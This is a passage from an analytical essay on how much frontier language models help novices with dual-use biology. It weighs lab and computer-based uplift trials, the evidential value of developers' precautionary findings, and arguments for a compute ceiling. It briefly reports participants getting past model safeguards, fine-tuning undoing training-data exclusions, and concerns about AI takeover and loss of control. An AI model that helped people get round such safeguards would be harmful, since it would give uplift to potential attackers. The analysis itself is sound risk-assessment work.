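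The trial therefore cannot rule out a doubling of the success rate. It is better evidence against a very large effect. If models had made success five times as likely, about 25 people in the model group should have finished, but only four did.

The researchers planned the trial expecting many more successes, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Doubling the internet group's odds of 5/71 would raise its success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. The trial would therefore have failed about two times in three to detect a model that nearly doubled the share of novices who finished.

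A standard formula shows how large a trial would need to be to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with models. If *p*₀ is 6.6% and *p*₁ is 12.3%, *n* is about 320, roughly four times the group size in this trial.

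More people completed the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. In the model group, 53 of 77 people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 42 of 76 in the internet group. A gap at least that large in the models' favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded in the model group and 40 of 64 in the internet group, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance only 2.5% of the time. This second comparison deserves some caution because the people who stayed may have differed between the groups, and the researchers had also tested several other tasks. But the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average, which also suggests that the models helped.

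The model group also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. Pooling the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen in advance. However, it uses more of the data and suggests that models probably helped a little.

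The 1.42 estimate is not comparable with the 2.53× from Anthropic's planning trial, because Anthropic compared scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared success rates in the laboratory.

### Why the models did not help more

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and readily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and people who used models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end of the trial, people in the model group rated the models less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without models had become more convinced that they were missing out.

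The models did worst on DNA assembly, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. The group using models submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. A specialist might have noticed the errors, but a novice often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Tests that experts write in technical language can miss this problem.

The trial also complicates the dispute over tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet 55% of people with only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA was harder than they had expected, although it depends heavily on analysing sequences. Sceptics may therefore have overrated manual skill as a barrier, at least for growing cells. But if beginners can learn that skill from videos, they are more dangerous than sceptics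 assumed even without a model, and a model adds less to the danger.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, acquire materials from outside or combine the separate tasks into one project, and some of the work was simplified. It was harder in other ways. Participants worked alone, with four hours of training in the use of language models, and had eight weeks, whereas Anthropic assumes that attackers have up to a year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk".

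### Novices at a computer

Models helped novices much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), where all the work took place at a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks, each under only one of these conditions. There were eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4, which only 11% of participants used.

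Zhang and colleagues report that people with models were "4.16× more accurate", and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure in similar words. The figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies, and its 95% range is 2.63 to 6.87. People without models were about 5% accurate, which means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which agrees with the rise from about 5% to over 17% that Zhang and colleagues also report. People with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. The gap between the two ratios grows with the starting accuracy. If people without models were 50% accurate, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

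The improvement was still very large. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On its questions about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was molecular biology, where novices with models scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

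But novices using the models scored lower than the best model did alone. On the molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with models. On LAB-Bench, the model alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The participants did not always know when to trust an answer, and people who learn to use models better might gain more than these novices did.

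The long-form virology task, which resembles the long virology tasks Anthropic used for Opus 4, was the only one of the eight where models did not help. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as statistically similar. They suggest models did not help because every participant had been given the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find the method. The result is weak evidence by itself, since they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

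The study also has broader weaknesses. Ten people answered most of the written questions, and some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at using AI than most beginners. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models indicated no difficulty getting past the safeguards, which they take as evidence that safeguards barely work. That inference is too strong, because a participant who mentions no difficulty may never have encountered a safeguard, and an exam question may look less suspicious than a real attempt to make a weapon.

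### How both results can be true

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. If models had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, about 23% of the model group, or 17 or 18 people, would have finished, but only four did. The risk ratio would have been 3.4, which is outside the trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62. Only an effect near the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' range would fit, because an odds ratio of 2.63 corresponds to a risk ratio of 2.4.

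The better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. A participant working at a computer can succeed by copying a model's answer, while one in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure, notice when it has failed and try again.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60% of novices can find a workable method online and 10% of those can carry it out, so 6% succeed overall. If a model helps 90% find a workable method but leaves their practical skills unchanged, 9% succeed. The share of novices with a workable method rises by 30 percentage points, but the share who succeed rises by only 3. The long-form virology result fits this pattern, since the advantage of having a model disappeared once everyone had the key paper.

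If this explanation is right, the written tests behind the 2025 findings correctly showed that models of that generation could give novices information and reasoning they could not easily get elsewhere. But novices' practical success would not necessarily rise by the same proportion.

Models do not always improve written plans either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which non-experts planned attacks with or without help from a model. Experts judged the instructions in some of the model-assisted plans to be as good as an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. This differs from Anthropic's result for Opus 4, perhaps because the two trials used different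 models, scoring rubrics and standards for what counts as material.

### What trials with people leave open

Trials with people avoid some weaknesses of written tests but have other problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. One pointed out that a trial has to follow a particular route to a harmful result, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Hong and colleagues studied one model process for making a virus, so their result provides little evidence about toxins or bacteria, or about the planning and acquisition that come before laboratory work.

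Several interviewees worried about who takes part in these trials, because researchers cannot recruit terrorists and instead use students or professionals, whose motives differ. A participant's experience with AI also matters. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

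It is also hard to compare people with and without AI reliably, because companies can change a model during a trial and people in the control group can use AI secretly. Hong and colleagues handled the second problem well by blocking AI tools on the control group's devices and networks. Four of the 76 people in that group still admitted to occasional use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The researchers chose to add new models as companies released them, which made the trial more realistic but means the result describes a changing set of tools.

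The hardest problem is that a trial measures what people can do now, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what they will be able to do over the next few years. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people often confuse the two. Proposed remedies include access to fixed versions of models, shared libraries of tasks, and measuring how well participants use AI. These would make trials easier to compare, but none would show how skilled future users will become.

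More radically, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends replacing formal significance tests with detailed descriptions of how AI changes the way people work, on the grounds that regulators do not currently need a single "go/no-go" result. The laboratory trial partly supports this, since its record of intermediate steps was more informative than its nine successes. But developers have to decide whether a model is below a threshold, so they need to estimate how much the model helps and know how uncertain that estimate is.

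Trials with people are also much slower to repeat than written tests, because each new model requires a new group of participants. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year, and Chan and colleagues still discussed the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues as evidence about what novices can do in the laboratory. Written scores have risen considerably since that trial, so it is much weaker evidence about later models than about Opus 4.

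## How far a precautionary finding should change belief

Most people who hear that a developer could not rule out a dangerous ability in a model have not read the model's system card or followed the trials with novices. The announcement still gives them some evidence, because a developer is more likely to make it about a model that has crossed the threshold than about one that has not. The larger the ratio between those two probabilities, the more the announcement should change their belief.

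### The declaration as evidence

Expressed as odds, a probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule that connects them:

odds after = odds before × P(*D* if crossed) / P(*D* if not crossed)

Here *D* is the declaration, P is the probability that the developer makes it, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio.

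Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold, and that the developer issues a precautionary finding for 95% of models that have crossed it and 40% of models that have not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. The finding therefore raises their odds from 0.25 to 0.59, a probability of about 37%. They should take the danger more seriously than before but still think the model is probably below the threshold.

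If the developer makes a declaration for 80% of the models that are below the threshold, the ratio is only about 1.2, and her probability rises to about 23%. By comparison, *Sense and sensibility*, a paper on detecting changes in data over time, treats a ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a condition and one below 0.1 as strong evidence against it.

If a developer would issue a precautionary finding for half of the models that have not crossed a risk threshold, its finding can at most double a reader's odds that the model has crossed, even if it flags every model that has. In general, a finding can multiply those odds by at most one divided by the share of models below the threshold that the developer would flag, because no developer can flag more than 100% of the models above it.

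The result also depends on the listener's initial belief. With a ratio of 2.4, someone who began at 5% ends at about 11%, and someone who began at 50% ends at about 70%. Even if they agree about the developer's rule, they can disagree about how likely the model is to cross the threshold.

### Caution and clearances

A developer that used to issue precautionary findings for 40% of harmless models might come to issue them for 80%. Its test may have become worse, for example because questions leaked, or the developer may have become more cautious and lowered the score that triggers a finding.

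A lower cut-off also catches more of the dangerous models. If the scores of models above and below the risk threshold follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off low enough to raise the rate of false declarations from 40% to 80% also raises the rate of correct ones from 95% to about 99.7%. The table starts from a 20% probability in each case.

| Developer's rule | Declares if crossed | Declares if not crossed | Probability after a declaration | Probability after a clearance |
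|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2.0% |
| Worse test | 95% | 80% | 23% | 5.9% |
| Same test, lower cut-off | 99.7% | 80% | 24% | 0.4% |

When a developer becomes more cautious, its declarations are weaker evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, and its clearances are stronger evidence that a model has not. A worse test weakens both kinds of evidence. Someone who sees only that declarations have become more common therefore needs to know whether the developer changed its cut-off or lost confidence in its test questions.

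Medical students learn a similar rule, that a negative result on a sensitive test, one that detects nearly everyone with a disease, should rule the disease out. In *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019) criticise this rule and call sensitivity an incomplete guide, because a doctor wants to know how likely the disease is after the result. In the table, the worse test is as sensitive as the original, but the probability of danger after a clearance is nearly three times as high.

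Anthropic's clearance of Claude Sonnet 4 could in principle be more informative than its declaration about Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 despite its inconclusive virology scores, so the clearance is weaker evidence than it would have been under a strict rule.

### Nobody knows the real error rates

Researchers can't measure how often a developer's declarations are right, because they have no set of models whose true status is known. They could instead try to predict from a company's rules what it would do with a safe model and with a dangerous one, but the rules are mostly too vague for that. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.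 The team concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what companies will decide.

Some declarations clearly have likelihood ratios close to 1. Anthropic chose ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 in advance, and OpenAI classified GPT-5's reasoning model as High mainly to prepare for later ones, so outsiders learned little about either model from these steps. Anthropic's later statement that its tests had failed to rule out the threshold was more informative. The declaration about ChatGPT agent probably had a higher ratio, since OpenAI had released o3 a few months earlier without making such a declaration.

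### Counting the evidence once

Someone who reads the system card should update on its contents instead of the company's declaration. Suppose a reader moves from 20% to 37% because of the published scores. If he then multiplies his odds by 2.4 again because of the declaration, he reaches 59%, but he has counted the same scores twice, since the company based its declaration on them.

*Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) discusses a similar problem about a person's own judgements. One fact "screens off" another when it makes the other redundant as evidence. For example, a suspect's fingerprints suggest that she was at the scene of the crime, but once a detective knows that she was there, they add nothing to the case against her. Weatherson argues against the view that a judgement screens off the evidence behind it. For readers of a system card, it is much more plausible that the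 evidence screens off the company's decision, which would tell them nothing more about the model if they already knew everything the company knew.

The details can also be far more informative than the declaration. Consider two guesses about how much Opus 4 really improved novices' plans in Anthropic's trial. One is 2.8×, the most that Anthropic considered acceptable, and the other is 1.53×, the figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. The likelihood ratio between them is:

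exp{[(*x* − *b*)² − (*x* − *a*)²] / (2 × SE²)}

Here *x*, *a* and *b* are the natural logarithms of the measured 2.53×, of 2.8× and of 1.53×, and SE is the standard error of *x*. The system card doesn't define its ± signs, so the evidence for 2.8× over 1.53× could be strong or almost nil. If the signs give standard deviations, and each group had nine people, the measured result is about 33 times as likely under 2.8× as under 1.53×. If they give half-widths of 95 per cent intervals, the factor is 4.4, and if they give standard errors, it is only 1.5. Even the factor of 33 only compares two levels of help with a written plan, and doesn't show that a model giving 2.8× has crossed CBRN-3.

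Readers rarely know everything the developer knew. The LessWrong page *screening off* allows that a person's belief can still be evidence after we learn their arguments, as when a developer has private information. Ho and Berg counted ten biological assessments in Anthropic's report on Opus 4 and four in OpenAI's on o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's declaration about Opus 4 adds a little to the published results, because the company withheld some scores and its model of real-world uplift. OpenAI's judgement that its models were "on the cusp" of High adds more, because OpenAI published no measure of how close they were, but readers must also take more of that judgement on trust.

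Google DeepMind did not explain why it reversed its precautionary finding on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so outsiders have to treat the reversal as a clearance with unknown error rates. It should still lower their estimate of the probability that the model crosses the threshold, because the company had more time and information than when it made the original finding.

### Incentives to under-report

Strict safeguards cost money and can drive users away, so a developer has a reason to avoid declaring that its model may cross a biological risk threshold. Ho and Berg argue that developers may under-report biological abilities, or test for them too little, to avoid the friction that safety measures cause. They infer this from developers' motives and do not claim to have caught a company doing it. They noticed that the biology section of OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini seemed much shorter than those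 for o1 and o3-mini, but a shorter section is weak evidence of a hidden danger.

Testing too little would help a company only if it waits for signs of danger before adopting safeguards. A rule like Anthropic's would require safeguards even without those signs.

Anthropic was clearly worried about the commercial cost of its safeguards. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year when Opus 4 came out, and Jared Kaplan told TIME while the company was finalising the safeguards, "We really don't want to impact customers". Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 openly redirects users to a less powerful model when its biology restrictions apply.

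A declaration is stronger evidence if the developer is reluctant to make one. Suppose it declares only 80% of the models that have crossed the threshold and 10% of those that have not. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and a declaration raises a 20% probability to 67%. A clearance is less reassuring, though, because it lowers the probability to about 5%, compared with 2% under the original rule in the table.

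*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers can show good intentions, examines how hard a signal is to fake without taking the action that should go with it. Any company can write that it could not rule out a danger. Classifiers that block paying customers are harder to fake, so these safeguards are better evidence of the company's sincerity than its written statement, but they don't show that the company was right.

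The cost is also easy to exaggerate. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, which leaves most customers unaffected. Building the safeguards was the expensive part, and extending them to another model is comparatively cheap, so a company's later declarations are weaker signals. Anthropic's decision to treat the small Claude Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 probably cost it far less than its decision on Opus 4.

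### Incentives to over-report

Warning that a model may be dangerous can make the model seem powerful and the company seem responsible. After reading the Claude 4 system card, the technology news site The Stack concluded that the risks remained low and suggested that a cynic might wonder about the marketing value of such warnings when there were more than 1,700 competing models. An opinion piece in DRJ, a trade journal for people who plan for business disruption, named three groups that such warnings might impress: heads of corporate security, compliance teams that need evidence somebody considered the danger, and policymakers and journalists. On this view, a reputation for safety brings influence over regulation, which eventually becomes a competitive advantage.

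The accusation became political in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the general public and gave access to about 40 selected companies. Entrepreneur reports that critics, including President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning it used safety warnings to shape regulation in its own interest. The warnings about Mythos were largely about cybersecurity.

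These critics make a good case that warnings can be profitable, but they offer much less evidence that any developer inflated a biological finding. The Stack comes closest because it relied on the system card. However, one passage it quotes is about whether the models could speed up computational biology, and a model could be poor at that and still help a novice.

Over-reporting would also be hard to prove from the pattern of declarations. In May 2025 Anthropic made a precautionary finding for its flagship model and cleared its smaller one. A company trying to make its flagship look impressive would have done that, but so would an honest company whose flagship was more capable. Google DeepMind's withdrawal of its finding is slightly more useful evidence, because a company that wanted its model to look dangerous would have had no reason to withdraw it. But avoiding the cost of safeguards would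 also have been a reason to withdraw the finding.

A developer that is eager to warn might issue a precautionary finding for 98% of models that have crossed the threshold and 90% of those that have not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so a finding raises a 20% probability that a model has crossed to 21%. Someone who cannot tell whether a company is eager or reluctant to warn should use a ratio between 1.1 and 8, probably near 1.1 if the company now issues such findings for most of its models.

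A company could act on both incentives at once, exaggerating the danger in its announcements while keeping its safeguards cheap and narrow, and outsiders have little protection against either. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies made no commitment to involve internal auditors, and that most did not document a dedicated executive risk officer. TIME pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic would face no external penalty for breaking its policy beyond damage to its reputation. California has since passed SB-53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law may encourage cautious declarations, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

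CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI companies' motives may diverge from those of their home states. A finding by an American company is therefore not a finding by the United States, and a rival government may suspect commercial or political motives that it cannot check.

### Probability and weight

Two people can both put the chance of a crossing at 37% even though one has heard only the declaration and the other has spent a year testing the model and got mixed results. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes separates the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight on how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but Keynes thinks it always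 adds weight, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

A precautionary finding can therefore raise the probability while the weight of evidence behind it remains low. The listener who moves from 20% to 37% has learned one fact, which doesn't distinguish well between safe and dangerous models. She should expect a good trial to change her estimate considerably, and much more than it would change the estimate of the person who spent a year testing.

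The finding is also partly about the weight of the evidence. A developer that cannot rule out a crossing is saying that its evidence is too thin or too mixed to settle the question. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes that Keynes later wrote, in his *General Theory*, that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable". "Very uncertain" does not mean "probable" either, so a developer's doubt alone does not show that a crossing is likely.

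Weight is hard to measure. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, defines it as the quantity of relevant evidence in an argument's premises, but there is no agreed way to add a virology score to an expert's opinion. Leaked test questions cause a more basic problem. Learning of the leak is new evidence, so by Keynes's account the weight should rise, even though the developer now has less reliable information about its model than it thought. Keynes also describes weight as a balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance, which handles the leak better because the developer has discovered that it was more ignorant than it believed. He admitted he was unsure how important the idea was, but it is useful here because a single percentage cannot show whether anyone has looked hard for the answer.

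### What would change the estimate most

A developer's positive determination that a model had crossed the threshold would be much stronger evidence than a precautionary finding. Suppose developers make such a determination for 30% of models that have crossed and only 1% of those that have not. The determination would then be 30 times as likely for a model that has crossed, and it would raise a 20% probability of crossing to 88%. Anthropic made no such determination about Opus 4, and Kaplan told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." Anthropic's later statement that it thinks Claude Sonnet 5 can significantly help novices comes closer, but it reports a belief rather than the result of a new trial.

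Replication by outsiders would remove much of the doubt about incentives. Ho and Berg suggest placing more trust in bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's CAISI, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. But these bodies may not get access to a model before its release, and they have published results less often than the developers. A replication would also add little if it reused the developer's questions, so the most useful one would test the same claim by a different method.

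A larger laboratory trial would add the most weight because it would directly test whether novices do better with a model. If, for illustration, a model over the threshold doubles a novice's odds of success and a model below it has no effect, a trial with about 320 people in each group would detect the doubling about 80% of the time and wrongly report an effect about 5% of the time. For the listener at 37%, a positive result, with a likelihood ratio of 16, would raise her probability to about 90%, and a negative result, with a ratio of 0.21, would lower it to about 11%.

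The 2025 trial with 153 novices had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. On the same assumptions, its negative result has a ratio of 0.67, which would lower her probability from 37% to about 29%. That figure applies to the trial's models as a group.

A larger trial would narrow the margin of error, but it could still be wrong about the threshold because the tasks and the time allowed would be no closer to those of a real attack. Ho and Berg suggest that developers could run such studies regularly, perhaps every six months, because running one for every new model might cost too much.

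## Whether such findings can justify an international compute ceiling

An estimated 37% chance that a model has crossed a biological threshold leaves open how to respond. In 2025 the developers addressed their doubts by adding safeguards to their own models. An international compute ceiling would restrict every developer, including those whose models nobody suspects, so doubt about one model is only part of the argument needed to justify it.

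### How policymakers have used the findings

The *International AI Safety Report*, a series of scientific assessments that world leaders requested at a 2023 summit in Britain, reviewed the findings in an October 2025 update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). The update covered Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and described their extra safeguards as precautionary. It concluded that the implications for policy "remain uncertain", because laboratory evaluations may not capture how complex it is to develop a weapon in practice.

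The full edition of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) lists the findings among the main developments of the previous year. It describes the companies' uncertainty carefully but presents some of the evidence generously. It cites Anthropic's report for a "real-world uplift study" in which models gave substantial assistance, but this is evidently the small planning trial, which involved no laboratory work. Its summary of developers' decisions includes the alert for Deep Think but omits Google DeepMind's later conclusion that the model was below the threshold. It covers only evidence from before December 2025, so it could not include the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

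Neither edition proposes a compute ceiling, and the February one makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

California offers the clearest route from a precautionary finding to a law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, and asked a group of academics for advice. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025, less than a month after Anthropic released Opus 4. The report cited Anthropic's decision as part of the evidence that weapons risks had grown since the March draft. It also misstated that decision, saying Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards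 "were not needed", the opposite of what Anthropic meant.

The slip did not weaken their recommendations, which mostly aimed to produce better evidence. They wanted developers to disclose more, outsiders to test models, the law to protect whistleblowers, and someone to collect reports of harm. They also advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. They discussed training compute as one possible way to decide which developers a law should cover, but did not discuss capping it.

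The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53, the bill that followed, as an attempt to implement these recommendations with "a very light-touch approach". The finding on Opus 4 was therefore a small part of the case for a law that mainly requires openness.

Researchers who start from biological risk have also tended to recommend measures other than a compute ceiling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies, practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, ways to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from openly released models, and screening of DNA orders. Chan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with responsibilities that grow as models reach higher capability thresholds.

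### What the proposals for a ceiling rest on

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would already cover some models in use today.

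Countries would also have to find existing AI chips and bring them under supervision. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues want it to cover every country because they think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

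They say the halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They list new biological weapons among several other dangers that a halt would reduce, and hope that people who do not fear a takeover might support it for such reasons. But they also write that humanity could probably survive those other dangers. Their reference list includes neither the Opus 4 system card nor the one for ChatGPT agent.

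Earlier proposals had similar aims. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft intended to stop a race to "godlike AI", appeared well before any of the findings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mainly discusses how governments could stop a training run above a critical level of compute, for example by controlling chip supplies or requiring licences. It came out in June 2025, after Anthropic's finding but before those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

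None of these proposals rests mainly on the biological findings. The findings are still relevant, since a government may have reasons for a treaty that its drafters did not emphasise. But anyone who cites the findings as the main grounds for a ceiling is making a new argument and cannot rely on MIRI's.

The calls to slow AI development in late 2026 also had other grounds. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits and not cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor how AI behaves (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but did not say where the first limit should be.

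Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* He also announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. He wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people can keep control of it. The reasons given concern control of AI, and none of the three measures caps training compute.

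Governments have been slow to agree. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, although do Rosario expected a possible clash with the new Democratic Congress. Elsewhere, PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to open their markets only to companies that accept testing and independent audits. They too emphasise loss of control.

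### The argument from biology

An argument for a ceiling that did start from the biological findings would need five premises:

1. A model may have crossed the threshold.
2. If it has, the harm would be catastrophic.
3. Developers' safeguards are not enough to prevent that harm.
4. A compute ceiling would prevent it.
5. The cost of the ceiling is proportionate to the harm.

The 2025 findings support only the first of these. Developers examined what their models could do, but did not estimate how many people would attempt an attack, whether an international treaty would stop them, or what the treaty would cost.

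The three companies found that their models may have crossed biological risk thresholds. A critic could fairly complain that the same is true of any model nobody has tested properly. The findings are somewhat more informative than that, since Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4 under the same rule. But the companies published no probabilities with their findings, and readers need to know how likely a crossing is before deciding what to do about it.

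A model that crosses a biological risk threshold will not necessarily lead to a catastrophic attack. In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still consider equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures serious obstacles for novices. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, which would be terrible but far less than a pandemic.

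A popular model has so many users that even very rare behaviour matters. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If one in ten million of them attempted an attack, and a model gave each attempt a 1% chance of success, there would be 70 attempts and about a 50% chance (1 − 0.99⁷⁰) that at least one succeeded. Both rates are invented, and the true ones could be thousands of times lower. The true rates determine how bad it would be for a model to cross a biological risk threshold, but the tests behind the 2025 findings measured neither.

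The argument for a ceiling assumes that safeguards are not enough. The best reason to doubt this premise is that, in Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers it added to Opus 4 blocked every harmful response. Anthropic also made the first finding, and it would be odd to trust its evidence that Opus 4 might be dangerous but ignore its evidence that the safeguards worked.

However, those tests covered one company's product. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards in general have improved but are still imperfect, and that researchers have got past them. They add that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and that users can remove its safeguards. Specialised biological tools are even less protected. Only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates genetic sequences, left data on viruses that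 infect humans out of its training, but Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which further training partly undid this.

The premise is plausible if it means that some developers' safeguards are inadequate. But the obvious remedy is to require adequate safeguards from everyone. A government would need another reason to limit training without trying that first.

A ceiling on new training would not remove the models that prompted the findings, such as Opus 4 and GPT-5, and the MIRI draft deliberately preserves access to current AI. Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments must control its use as well as further training. Their draft concentrates on training because they want to act before such a model exists. If the most alarming reading of the findings is correct, it is already too late to do that for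 biology, and the draft as written would do little about the existing models.

A defender of the ceiling can reply that the next models would be more dangerous. OpenAI's trend argument gives this some support, and scores did rise considerably between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. But the case for a ceiling then depends on a forecast about models nobody has trained, and on whether biological ability follows training compute closely enough for a cap to limit it. A finding about Opus 4 is only weak evidence on either point.

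Scher and colleagues consider their treaty's drawbacks proportionate to the risk because they find even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse the new powers to track chips and researchers.

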